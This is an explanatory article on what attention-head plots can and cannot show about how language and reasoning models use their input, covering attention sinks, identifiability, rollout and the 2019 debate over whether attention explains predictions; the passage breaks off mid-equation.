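# What attention-head visualisations can and cannot show about how reasoning models process input and generate answers

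## What an attention plot contains and how it is made

An attention plot is a heat map of one attention head, a small component of a language model that copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Each row is a position in the text, each column is a position it can draw on, and the colour of a cell shows how strongly the row's position draws on the column's. Almost all large language models are transformers, in which attention heads are the main way one word can affect the processing of another, so attention plots are an obvious place to look when asking how a model uses its input.

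Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format as a trace between opening and closing "think" markers, followed by a self-contained answer. The model may build its answer from the trace, or it may reach the answer by other means and produce the trace as a justification alongside it. Readers can't tell which from the text alone. An attention plot appears to offer evidence from inside the model, because it records how much positions in the answer drew on positions in the trace. The value of that evidence depends on what the numbers in the plot represent.

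### From text to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard layer as an attention block, with several heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. Both blocks read these vectors and add their results back to them. Each position therefore carries a running sum, called the residual stream, which all later layers can read. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

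Each column in an attention plot is labelled with a token, such as "the", but beyond the first layer the vector at that position also contains information that earlier heads have added from other positions. Elhage and colleagues think that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens. A bright cell in layer 30 therefore shows attention to whatever the model has accumulated at that position by then.

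Inside a head, each position has three vectors. Its query encodes what the position is looking for, its key what it can be matched on, and its value what it passes on. To score position j as a source for position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j (multiply the entries pairwise, add up the products) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, which keeps the scores in a moderate range:

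sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, for j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. A position may draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes after. A function called softmax then turns the scores in a row into shares, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total for the row:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

These shares are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, each row sums to 1, and they are all that the plot displays. The head goes on to use them for a weighted mix of the value vectors, which a matrix O of learned numbers converts into an addition to the residual stream:

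hᵢ = O (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ)

Many models add word order to this score formula through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as a single operation that joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, which justifies plotting heads one at a time.

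### One row worked by hand

Suppose the text "2 + 3 =" is split into four tokens, and an attention head at the last token produces the scores 2, 0, 2 and 1.

| Attended token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| + | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 |
| = | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 |

The exponentials add up to 18.50, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's mix at "=" is therefore 40% the value vector from "2", 40% the one from "3", 15% the one from "=" itself and 5% the one from "+". The bottom row of the plot shows these weights as two bright cells, a dim one and a nearly dark one. The rows above it are shorter, with three cells for "3", two for "+" and one for "2". That single cell has a weight of 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. The shorter rows are why an attention plot fills only the lower left triangle.

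In a plot of any size, the row labelled with a given token belongs to the step that produces the next token. If the model writes "5" after "=", a reader who wants to know what the head drew on for the "5" has to look at the row for "=", because the row for "5" belongs to the following step. Nobody can see a shift of one row in a picture of several thousand, but it matters when someone traces a particular word to a particular source.

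The weights are also relative. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the row unchanged. Raising only the score of "2", from 2 to 4, would cut the weight on "3" from 0.40 to 0.11, although the query and key for that cell had not changed. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's tool for browsing attention heads, points out that a head can therefore carry out a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. Inspecting a single cell will not reveal such a rule.

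### Getting the plot out of a model

The standard programs for generating text and for training language models do not keep these matrices. They use flash attention, which computes a head's output and discards the full matrix to save memory. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, wanted attention weights during training, so they kept an extra copy of the model with ordinary attention code. After the copy using flash attention had finished a response, they ran the prompt and response together through the extra copy in a single pass.

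One pass is enough because the causal mask makes each row depend only on the tokens up to that row. A model that receives the finished text all at once therefore recomputes the same rows it computed while writing, apart from rounding. The procedure requires the model's weights, so anyone can apply it to an open model, but only the developer can apply it to a closed one. Luger and colleagues could study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 because they work at Anthropic, and they released code and a demonstration on the open model Gemma 3 for outsiders.

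The amount of data is a harder problem. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads, so any text produces 1,920 attention plots. Its responses to the paper's mathematics problems averaged 4,208 tokens, and a plot for a response of that length has about 17.7 million cells, half of them blank because of the mask. All the plots for one such response contain about 34 billion cells, or 68 gigabytes at two bytes each.

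Every published attention plot involves selection, and often averaging too. Li and colleagues sampled five layers from the middle third of the network for their training method. For their analysis, they computed the average distance each head looks back, weighted by attention, then merged the 30% of heads with the shortest reach into one map and the 30% with the longest into another. Bogdan and colleagues averaged attention over all token pairs for each pair of sentences, which reduces the map of a 4,208-token response to about 144 sentences and roughly 21,000 cells. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, kept heads separate but averaged each one over many long prompts.

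These choices are reasonable, but each alters the picture. A map averaged over heads can show a pattern that no single head has. Averaging over prompts preserves patterns that depend on position but blurs those that depend on content, since position 200 holds different words in different prompts. When a 4,208-token plot is drawn as an image 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 18 cells, so a line one token wide will look bold if the plotting software takes the maximum of those cells and faint if it takes their mean. Zhang and colleagues noted that they had scaled the colours of two panels in one comparison independently, so equal colours there do not mean equal weights. Instead of drawing a large heat map, Luger and colleagues' tool prints the text, colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any other position, and shows the positions that token attends to when the user points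 at it.

### Reading the common shapes

A bright main diagonal, from top left to bottom right, means that each token attends to itself. A bright line parallel to it is a slash pattern, which Cheng and colleagues define as attention concentrated at a fixed offset Δ, so that row i is brightest at column i − Δ. The main diagonal also fits this definition, with an offset of 0. With an offset of 1, each token attends to the one just before it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, they found heads with offsets of 0, 1 and 2, and others with offsets above 500. In a large plot, offsets of 0, 1 and 2 look the same, so a report that a head "shows a diagonal" does not establish whether its tokens attend to themselves or to a nearby earlier token. Cheng and colleagues trace slashes mainly to the position encoding rather than to the meaning of the text.

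Attention can also stay close to the diagonal without keeping a constant distance. Li and colleagues' averaged map of short-reach heads in Qwen3-4B-Base shows a bright band with a sawtooth edge. Tokens within a stock phrase attend to their immediate neighbours, while attention at the start of a new phrase reaches further back and then shortens again.

A vertical stripe forms in a token's column when many later tokens attend to it. At the far left, the stripe usually marks an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its content. Further right, it marks a token that the model keeps using as it processes later text. Bogdan and colleagues searched for heads that concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences of the trace in this way and named them receiver heads.

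The shape most specific to reasoning models is a slanted line in the block where answer tokens attend to the trace. The answer comes last, so its rows are at the bottom of the plot, and the trace occupies the columns between the question and the answer. The block is the rectangle where those rows and columns cross. In many of the plots from Zhang and colleagues, a bright line starts at the rectangle's top left corner and runs down to the right, because the first answer tokens attend to the beginning of the trace and later tokens attend to later parts.

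Such a line in the answer block resembles a slash, but its slope depends on how quickly the answer works through the trace, whereas a slash always moves exactly one column per row. If an answer of 300 tokens retells 1,500 tokens of reasoning in order, the line advances about five columns per row and looks much flatter than the main diagonal. If the answer repeats a passage word for word, the line does advance one column per row, and within the block it is indistinguishable from a piece of a slash with a large offset. A reader can tell them apart by looking beyond the block. A positional slash continues at the same offset in other parts of the text and appears in other texts, whereas a line that follows repeated content stops where the repetition stops.

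The literature reviewed by Cheng and colleagues includes other named shapes, such as antidiagonals and scattered blocks, but these play little part in arguments about reasoning.

### Models without a full matrix

All of this assumes that a head computes a weight for every earlier token. In many current models, some or all layers do not.

Sliding-window layers, which let a token attend only to the last few hundred or few thousand tokens, differ least from ordinary attention layers. Their plots look the same except that they are blank outside a band along the diagonal. A strictly local pattern in such a plot is therefore a result of the layer's design and isn't evidence of which tokens were relevant.

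In sparse attention, a small auxiliary component called the indexer first selects a limited number of earlier positions, and the head computes weights only for those. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, Tencent's Hy4, released in November 2026, works this way in all 78 layers, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. If a text is shorter than the limit, the indexer selects every earlier position and the plot is complete. For longer texts, a blank cell can mean either that the head gave that position a negligible weight or that it never computed a weight for it.

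DeepSeek's recent models also compress the context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the keys and values of several consecutive tokens into one entry before attention takes place, so a column no longer stands for a single token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 of the 41 global attention layers select at most 512 entries, and the other 20 read a version of the context compressed 128 to 1. A plot from one of those 20 would have about 33 compressed columns for a 4,208-token trace. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents that model's successor, which uses only a sliding window in the first two of its 40 layers and adds compressed sparse attention in the other 38. DeepSeek trained the sparse attention from scratch, with no initial phase of full attention, so a researcher who switches the selection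 off does not recover a full matrix that the model learned to use. Some layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection, so a gap in one layer's plot can originate in another layer.

Linear attention removes the matrix altogether. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes it as ordinary attention without the softmax. The layer keeps a running summary and updates it with each new token instead of comparing that token with all earlier ones, so there is no row of weights to draw. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, 69 with linear attention and 24 with global attention. In Raschka's catalogue, Qwen3.8-27B has a similar mixture of 48 linear layers and 16 attention layers, and the language backbone of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has 40 recurrent layers and only 8 attention layers. The catalogue also lists an unusual model, GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, so a head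 in those layers has two attention patterns for the same text.

Full attention is still in use. The catalogue's entries for October 2026 include a coding model with 33 billion parameters and 52 ordinary attention layers. The models that Zhang, Bogdan, Li and their colleagues used to study reasoning also have a full matrix in every layer. Whether the patterns they found also appear in the newer designs would have to be tested, and nobody could use an attention plot to do that in the linear layers.

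### Four questions about a head

Suppose a complete plot contains the row worked out above, in which "=" gives 40% of its attention to "2" and 40% to "3". Saying that the head is adding the numbers combines four separate claims, about where the head attends, what it moves, whether the output depends on it, and what procedure it serves.

The plot directly shows only where the head attends, not what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues also show that a head splits into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit, built from queries and keys, determines the attention weights. The OV circuit, built from the values and the matrix O, determines what information the head moves and how that information changes the destination. Two heads with identical plots can therefore move different information. One might carry the size of each number to "=", while the other carries only the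 fact that a digit was there.

The model may not need a head even if that head carries the right information, because other heads or the feed-forward blocks can supply the same information. Zhang and colleagues turned to experiments for this reason, remarking that strong attention does not guarantee functional dependence. Even if the "5" does depend on the head, that doesn't show whether the model is calculating the sum or using the two digits to look up a memorised one.

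Researchers use other methods to answer questions that an attention plot leaves open. Ablation disables a component, such as a head, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on a different input, to test whether the output depends on it. Attention suppression blocks all attention to a chosen stretch of text and measures the effect on later tokens. In resampling, the researcher doesn't alter the model's internals but replaces a sentence of the trace, lets the model continue many times, and compares the answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as whether the sum is odd, from the model's activations. Feature-level tracing breaks activations down into features, which are directions that represent interpretable properties, and identifies which features produced an attention score or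 an output. With enough of these results, researchers can sometimes identify a circuit, a set of connected components that experiments show to carry out a particular task, and use it as evidence for a claim about the model's procedure.

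## Why an attention weight is not a measure of contribution

An attention plot shows how a head divided its attention. A token with a bright cell in its column can still contribute little to the model's next word, although readers often assume it contributed a lot. This can happen for several independent reasons, all of which follow from how a transformer computes its output. Most are visible in examples with two or three tokens.

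### Large weights on short vectors

How much a position adds to the residual stream depends on its attention weight and also on the length of its value vector after the matrix O has converted it. (The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Suppose a head attends to three tokens:

| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of converted value | Length of contribution |
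|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| A number | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A comma | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The start-of-text token gets 70% of the attention and adds the least, under a tenth of what the number adds.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the effect in BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. They ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through its 144 heads. Within a head, the length of the converted values typically varied by about 22% around the mean, and the variation was systematic. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that closes each passage, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that larger weights on this token went with shorter converted values (a rank correlation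 of −0.69), so its actual contribution was small. Rarer words had longer converted values (0.75), but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). Common words therefore contributed less because their converted values were shorter, which a plot of weights cannot show.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its converted value gives a better plot with little extra computation. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues recovered cleaner word alignments from these products than earlier researchers had from weights alone. But the products ignore direction. If two tokens add vectors of length 0.40 in opposite directions, the vectors sum to zero, yet the improved plot shows two strong contributions. A length also doesn't indicate whether an input helped or hurt the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness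 Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input that a method ranked highest. A positive score implies that the model's confidence should then fall, but sometimes it rose. Raw weights and length-adjusted weights did worst on this test because neither can be negative.

### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can produce the same output. If a head's value vectors have a single entry, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, then the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the largest weight in a plot of the first set and the smallest in a plot of the second, but everything the model computes from that head's output is identical.

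Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal situation in long texts. To leave the output unchanged, a shift in the weights has to satisfy one equation for each entry of the value vector, plus one more that keeps the sum at 1. A row of n weights in a head with d-dimensional values therefore has at least

n − d − 1

independent directions in which it can shift. In the example that is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1: whatever the middle token loses, the outer two gain in equal halves. For a row of 4,208 positions, the average length of the responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied, and a head with 128-dimensional values, it is 4,079. Softmax makes every weight positive, so there is always room for at least a small shift before some weight reaches zero.

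When one token holds nearly all the weight, there is little room to change the weights without changing the output, because the other weights are already close to zero and most shifts would soon make one of them negative. The theorem therefore casts more doubt on readings of diffuse rows than on readings of sharply peaked ones. The effect is easiest to see with repeated tokens. If two full stops have nearly the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other changes the plot but almost nothing else.

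Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separator tokens that raw attention has in the middle layers, which is consistent with what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method. But effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights can.

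A good reply to the theorem is that a head cannot produce every possible row of weights, because its weights have to come from queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a head with 128-dimensional queries can vary a row only by changing those 128 numbers, so the rows it can produce span at most 128 dimensions of variation within the 4,207-dimensional space of possible rows. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) tested whether a head could produce the alternative weights. They trained a small classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have required a score matrix of higher rank (more independent rows) than the head's 64-dimensional queries and keys could generate.

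That weakens the original argument but does not refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed their alternatives at random, so reachable ones may still exist, and they still concluded that attention weights are prone to be non-unique. Neither side disputes that the model computed the weights in the plot. The result undermines a narrower inference, that a visible difference between two rows means the head did something different.

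### Positions that no longer stand for their words

Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much of a position's vector in BERT earlier heads have brought in from other positions. They calculated how strongly the vector responds to a small change in each input token. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than the position's own in 30% of cases.

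The column labels still have some meaning, because a simple linear map could identify the original token from the final layer's vectors 93% of the time. Each position keeps a recognisable trace of its word but also carries much other information, and a head that attends there may be using either. These figures come from sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens, and a reasoning trace gives each position far more context to draw on.

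Mixing also occurs in older recurrent networks. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) points out that attention weights in these networks apply to vectors that represent words in context, and proposes changing the training so that each position's vector stays close to its word. For a model that is already trained, the usual approach is to trace attention back through the layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the best-known way of doing this, attention rollout. It treats each layer as passing on information in proportion to its attention weights. Since the residual stream also carries every position's vector forward unchanged, rollout assumes that half of each vector stays in place and half arrives through attention. With W as the attention matrix of a layer, averaged over heads, and I as the identity matrix (every position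 linked only to itself), the calculation is

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I
Rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose a model has two layers and processes the tokens X, Y and Z. In layer 1, Y gives 0.8 of its attention to X and 0.2 to itself, while Z attends only to itself. In layer 2, Z gives 0.9 to Y and 0.1 to itself, so the layer 2 plot shows no link between Z and X. With the half-and-half adjustment, Y's layer 1 output is 0.4 from X and 0.6 from Y, and Z's layer 2 output is 0.45 from Y's layer 1 output and 0.55 from Z's own. Rollout therefore attributes 0.18 of Z's final output to X (0.45 × 0.4), 0.27 to Y (0.45 × 0.6) and 0.55 to Z itself.

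Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input tokens one at a time with a blank and recorded how much each replacement changed the prediction. The final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, and rollout reached 0.71. A second method, attention flow, did about as well in that layer. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass through the network. The advantage over raw attention nearly vanished on a sentiment classifier, where they compared each method with a gradient-based measure of importance. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

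Rollout corrects only for the mixing of information between positions. It doesn't use value vectors, so applying it to the weights in the first table of this section would still give a misleading result. It also ignores the feed-forward blocks, and it assumes an even split between information that stays at a position and information that moves, which may not match what a model does. The 2020 tests used models without a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with one, rollout would be biased towards the beginning of the text.

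In a large model, this bias can lead rollout to assign almost everything to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that rollout assigns to it. If every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention, each layer transfers 30% of the remaining share, and after 48 layers less than a ten-millionth is left for all other tokens together. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a rival method based on perturbing attention and compares it with an adapted rollout on models that generate text. On a question-answering benchmark, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the rival method. Recent users of rollout have become more careful about what they claim. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of the attention matrices, and explicitly not of how the model's internal vectors change.

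### Heads with nothing to do

A head can plausibly give 60% of its attention to the first token. Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. If 100 tokens are equally irrelevant and score equally, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of all their values to the residual stream, whether or not that is useful. A head can avoid this by giving one token a high score and a value close to zero, which is how many attention sinks work. If that token scores 10 points above the other 99, it gets 99.6% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing.

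*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start-of-text token otherwise. In the paper's example, the start-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Most rows in a plot of this head therefore show intense attention to the start-of-text token, even though the head contributes least in those rows.

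The same researchers think sinks keep a deep model from blending its tokens until they become indistinguishable. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start-of-text token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models that the researchers trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, but those trained on longer texts did form them.

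Other research examines how sinks form. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the high scores to the angle between queries and the first token's key, not to the key's length, which is small. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token and the length of its residual-stream vector both jump around layer 2. Sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so meaning cannot explain them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are unavoidable in tasks where the model should act only when a trigger appears. There is probably no single mechanism, though. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components responsible in that model and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components.

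A sink does not reliably mark an idle head. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 open models. They scored every head in 12 ways, set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they selected heads by their attention to the first token, they could switch off an average of 4.6% before accuracy dropped by more than 1%, compared with 12.2% when they used the best other score for each model. This comparison slightly favours the other scores, because it uses the best of 11 for each model, but one of them, the average length of a head's output relative to others in its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models. The gap was widest in one fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, at 2.1% against 20.6%. In three models, attention to the first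 token worked slightly better than the other scores.

Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly half its heads have a strong sink by Barbero and colleagues' measure, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off only 17% of its heads at a time. The two groups used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many heads with a sink are still needed on some tokens. Whether a head is idle also depends on the input. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, so a plot made from one kind of text can misrepresent how the head behaves on another.

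A sink can even contribute more than any other token in the layer. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that silence a head from sinks that broadcast, sending the same substantial vector to every position. Both appear as the same vertical stripe in a visualisation, but they differ in the length of the sink's value vector. If a sink takes 95% of the weight and no value vector is longer than 1, the head can output zero only if the sink's value vector is no longer than about 0.053. In DINOv2, a family of image models, silencing sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length and were concentrated in early and middle layers, while broadcasting sinks had value vectors of normal length and were in deeper layers.

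Fesser and colleagues then intervened on both kinds. Setting the value of a silencing sink to zero changed little, as expected. Blocking attention to it was disruptive, because the weight then had to go to tokens with real content. Barbero and colleagues saw a severe case of this disruption in a small language model they had trained with a fixed start-of-text token. Removing the token when they ran the model raised its prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A sink may add almost nothing to a head's output and still be indispensable, so researchers need to define "contribution" before they can measure it.

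The most relevant finding for reasoning models is that sinks also occur in the middle of a trace. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, generated traces for competition mathematics problems with DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the size in which Bogdan and colleagues looked for receiver heads. Tokens at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward block then turned their vectors to almost the same direction as the start-of-text token's, and they began to attract attention from later positions. These sinks were mostly uninformative tokens and lasted for 2 to 22 layers. Wong and colleagues also found them in several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, where they were stronger after training on mathematics, but not in Llama-3.1 or Phi-4.

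A vertical stripe in the middle of a trace may mark a step that the model keeps returning to, or a token that serves as an attention sink for a few layers. The length of the token's value vector would help to distinguish the two, but an ordinary attention plot does not include it.

Some newer designs do not need silencing sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that multiply a head's output by a gate computed from the current token, so the gate can shut off the output when the head has nothing to add. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, these models had no attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists clipping and other changes to the attention formula that serve the same purpose. One of these changes adds a learned constant, or bias, to the total that softmax divides by. In the row worked out for "2 + 3 =", the exponentials add up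 to 18.50. Adding another 18.50 to the total would halve every weight, so the weights would sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

Plots from such models look cleaner, but the weights still don't measure contribution. A head can give a token a weight of 0.9 and then multiply the result by a gate of 0.01. A plot that leaves out the gate is then as misleading as one that shows a sink. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating removed the silencing sinks and increased the number of broadcasting ones.

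### What averaging hides

Researchers often merge heads or layers to fit a plot on a page, as Li and colleagues did with their maps of short-reach and long-reach heads. Suppose one head gives token X a weight of 0.9 and token Y 0.1, and a second head does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each token, which describes neither head. Now suppose both heads give X a weight of 0.9 but add equal and opposite vectors for it. X is the brightest cell in the average map, but the vectors cancel, so X contributes nothing to the layer's attention output.

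Attention sinks make averaging over heads more misleading because they are so common. If eight heads out of ten put 0.95 on the first token and only one puts 0.8 on the step the model needs, the average is at least 0.76 for the first token and can be as low as 0.08 for the step. Averaging over layers similarly dilutes attention that appears in only a few of them. A cell with a weight of 0.6 in 2 layers out of 48, and close to zero in the rest, averages about 0.025. Brunner and colleagues also objected to adding up a position's attention across layers because the position may hold a different mixture of inputs in each layer.

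Plotting every head separately avoids these errors, but a single head may not be the right unit either. One head can have several unrelated behaviours, and one behaviour can be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer model, made up of 100,000 simple features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads, with positive or negative signs. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

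Many of the unrestricted features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues, who describe these results as preliminary, suggest that such a feature may detect changes from one token to the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a plot of a single head could not show the subtraction, and a plot of the average over the heads involved would show two bright cells side by side.

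## Experiments on whether attention weights explain a prediction

A large attention weight can accompany a small contribution, but the arithmetic doesn't show how often this misleads readers. Researchers have argued about that since 2019, when two groups independently tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and a third group disputed part of the evidence.

The models in these experiments were much simpler than current language models. A recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, produced one vector for each word. An attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a small classifier used the weighted average to make a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Most of these models had only one set of attention weights per text, directly before the output, so their predictions should have been easy to explain from those weights.

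### Shuffled and substituted weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention's ranking of the words in a text with the rankings given by two other measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. A gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. On the IMDb film reviews, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A tau of 0.37 means that the two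 rankings agree on roughly 68 pairs in 100. The tau with gradients rose to 0.65 when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that handles each word separately.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither measure is a ground truth for importance, and many irrelevant words can lower tau. But on all but one data set, the two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, and noise alone would not explain why attention agreed with them so much better without the recurrent network.

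The second test changed the attention weights and kept everything else in the trained model fixed. In one negative review, attention was concentrated on "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a median of only 0.006. The test also included a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For this review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the prediction remained confidently negative. For many other texts, it found weights close to the maximum possible difference, which occurs when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words.

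The recurrent network probably accounts for much of this. If it has already spread the evidence for a negative verdict over most positions, almost any weighted average of them will also give a negative verdict. But when the model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, apparently because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

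### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the final attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used questions sorted into ten topics and three sets of reviews sorted by rating.

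Experiments that set a single attention weight to zero gave some evidence that attention weights explain a prediction. In models that attend to the sentences of a document, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the decision in 8 to 12% of documents while zeroing a random one did not. The reverse was much rarer. In 84 to 90% of documents, however, neither change altered the decision, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

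Next, the researchers removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order but more than ranking by gradients, which here measure how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models with a network that mixes context before the attention layer, the number of texts where gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where attention did. In some models, the decision didn't change until most of a text's hundreds of words had been removed, including all the brightest ones in the attention plot.

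Serrano and Smith also varied how far that mixing reached. Decisions changed sooner in models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Both 2019 studies found that attention weights explain more when each position still represents its own word.

### A trained adversary

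Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with substituted weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that this component could produce the substitutes. They had also searched for substitutes separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output number steady, an excess of freedom similar to the one in Brunner and colleagues' theorem. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

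Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several checks. The simplest was to train the same model with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally. This barely lowered performance on two news data sets, and they excluded both from the dispute because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable. For short film-review sentences (SST), they were surprisingly stable.

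Their main experiment trained a complete second model, a, to imitate the predictions of the original model, b, while attending differently. It minimised

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

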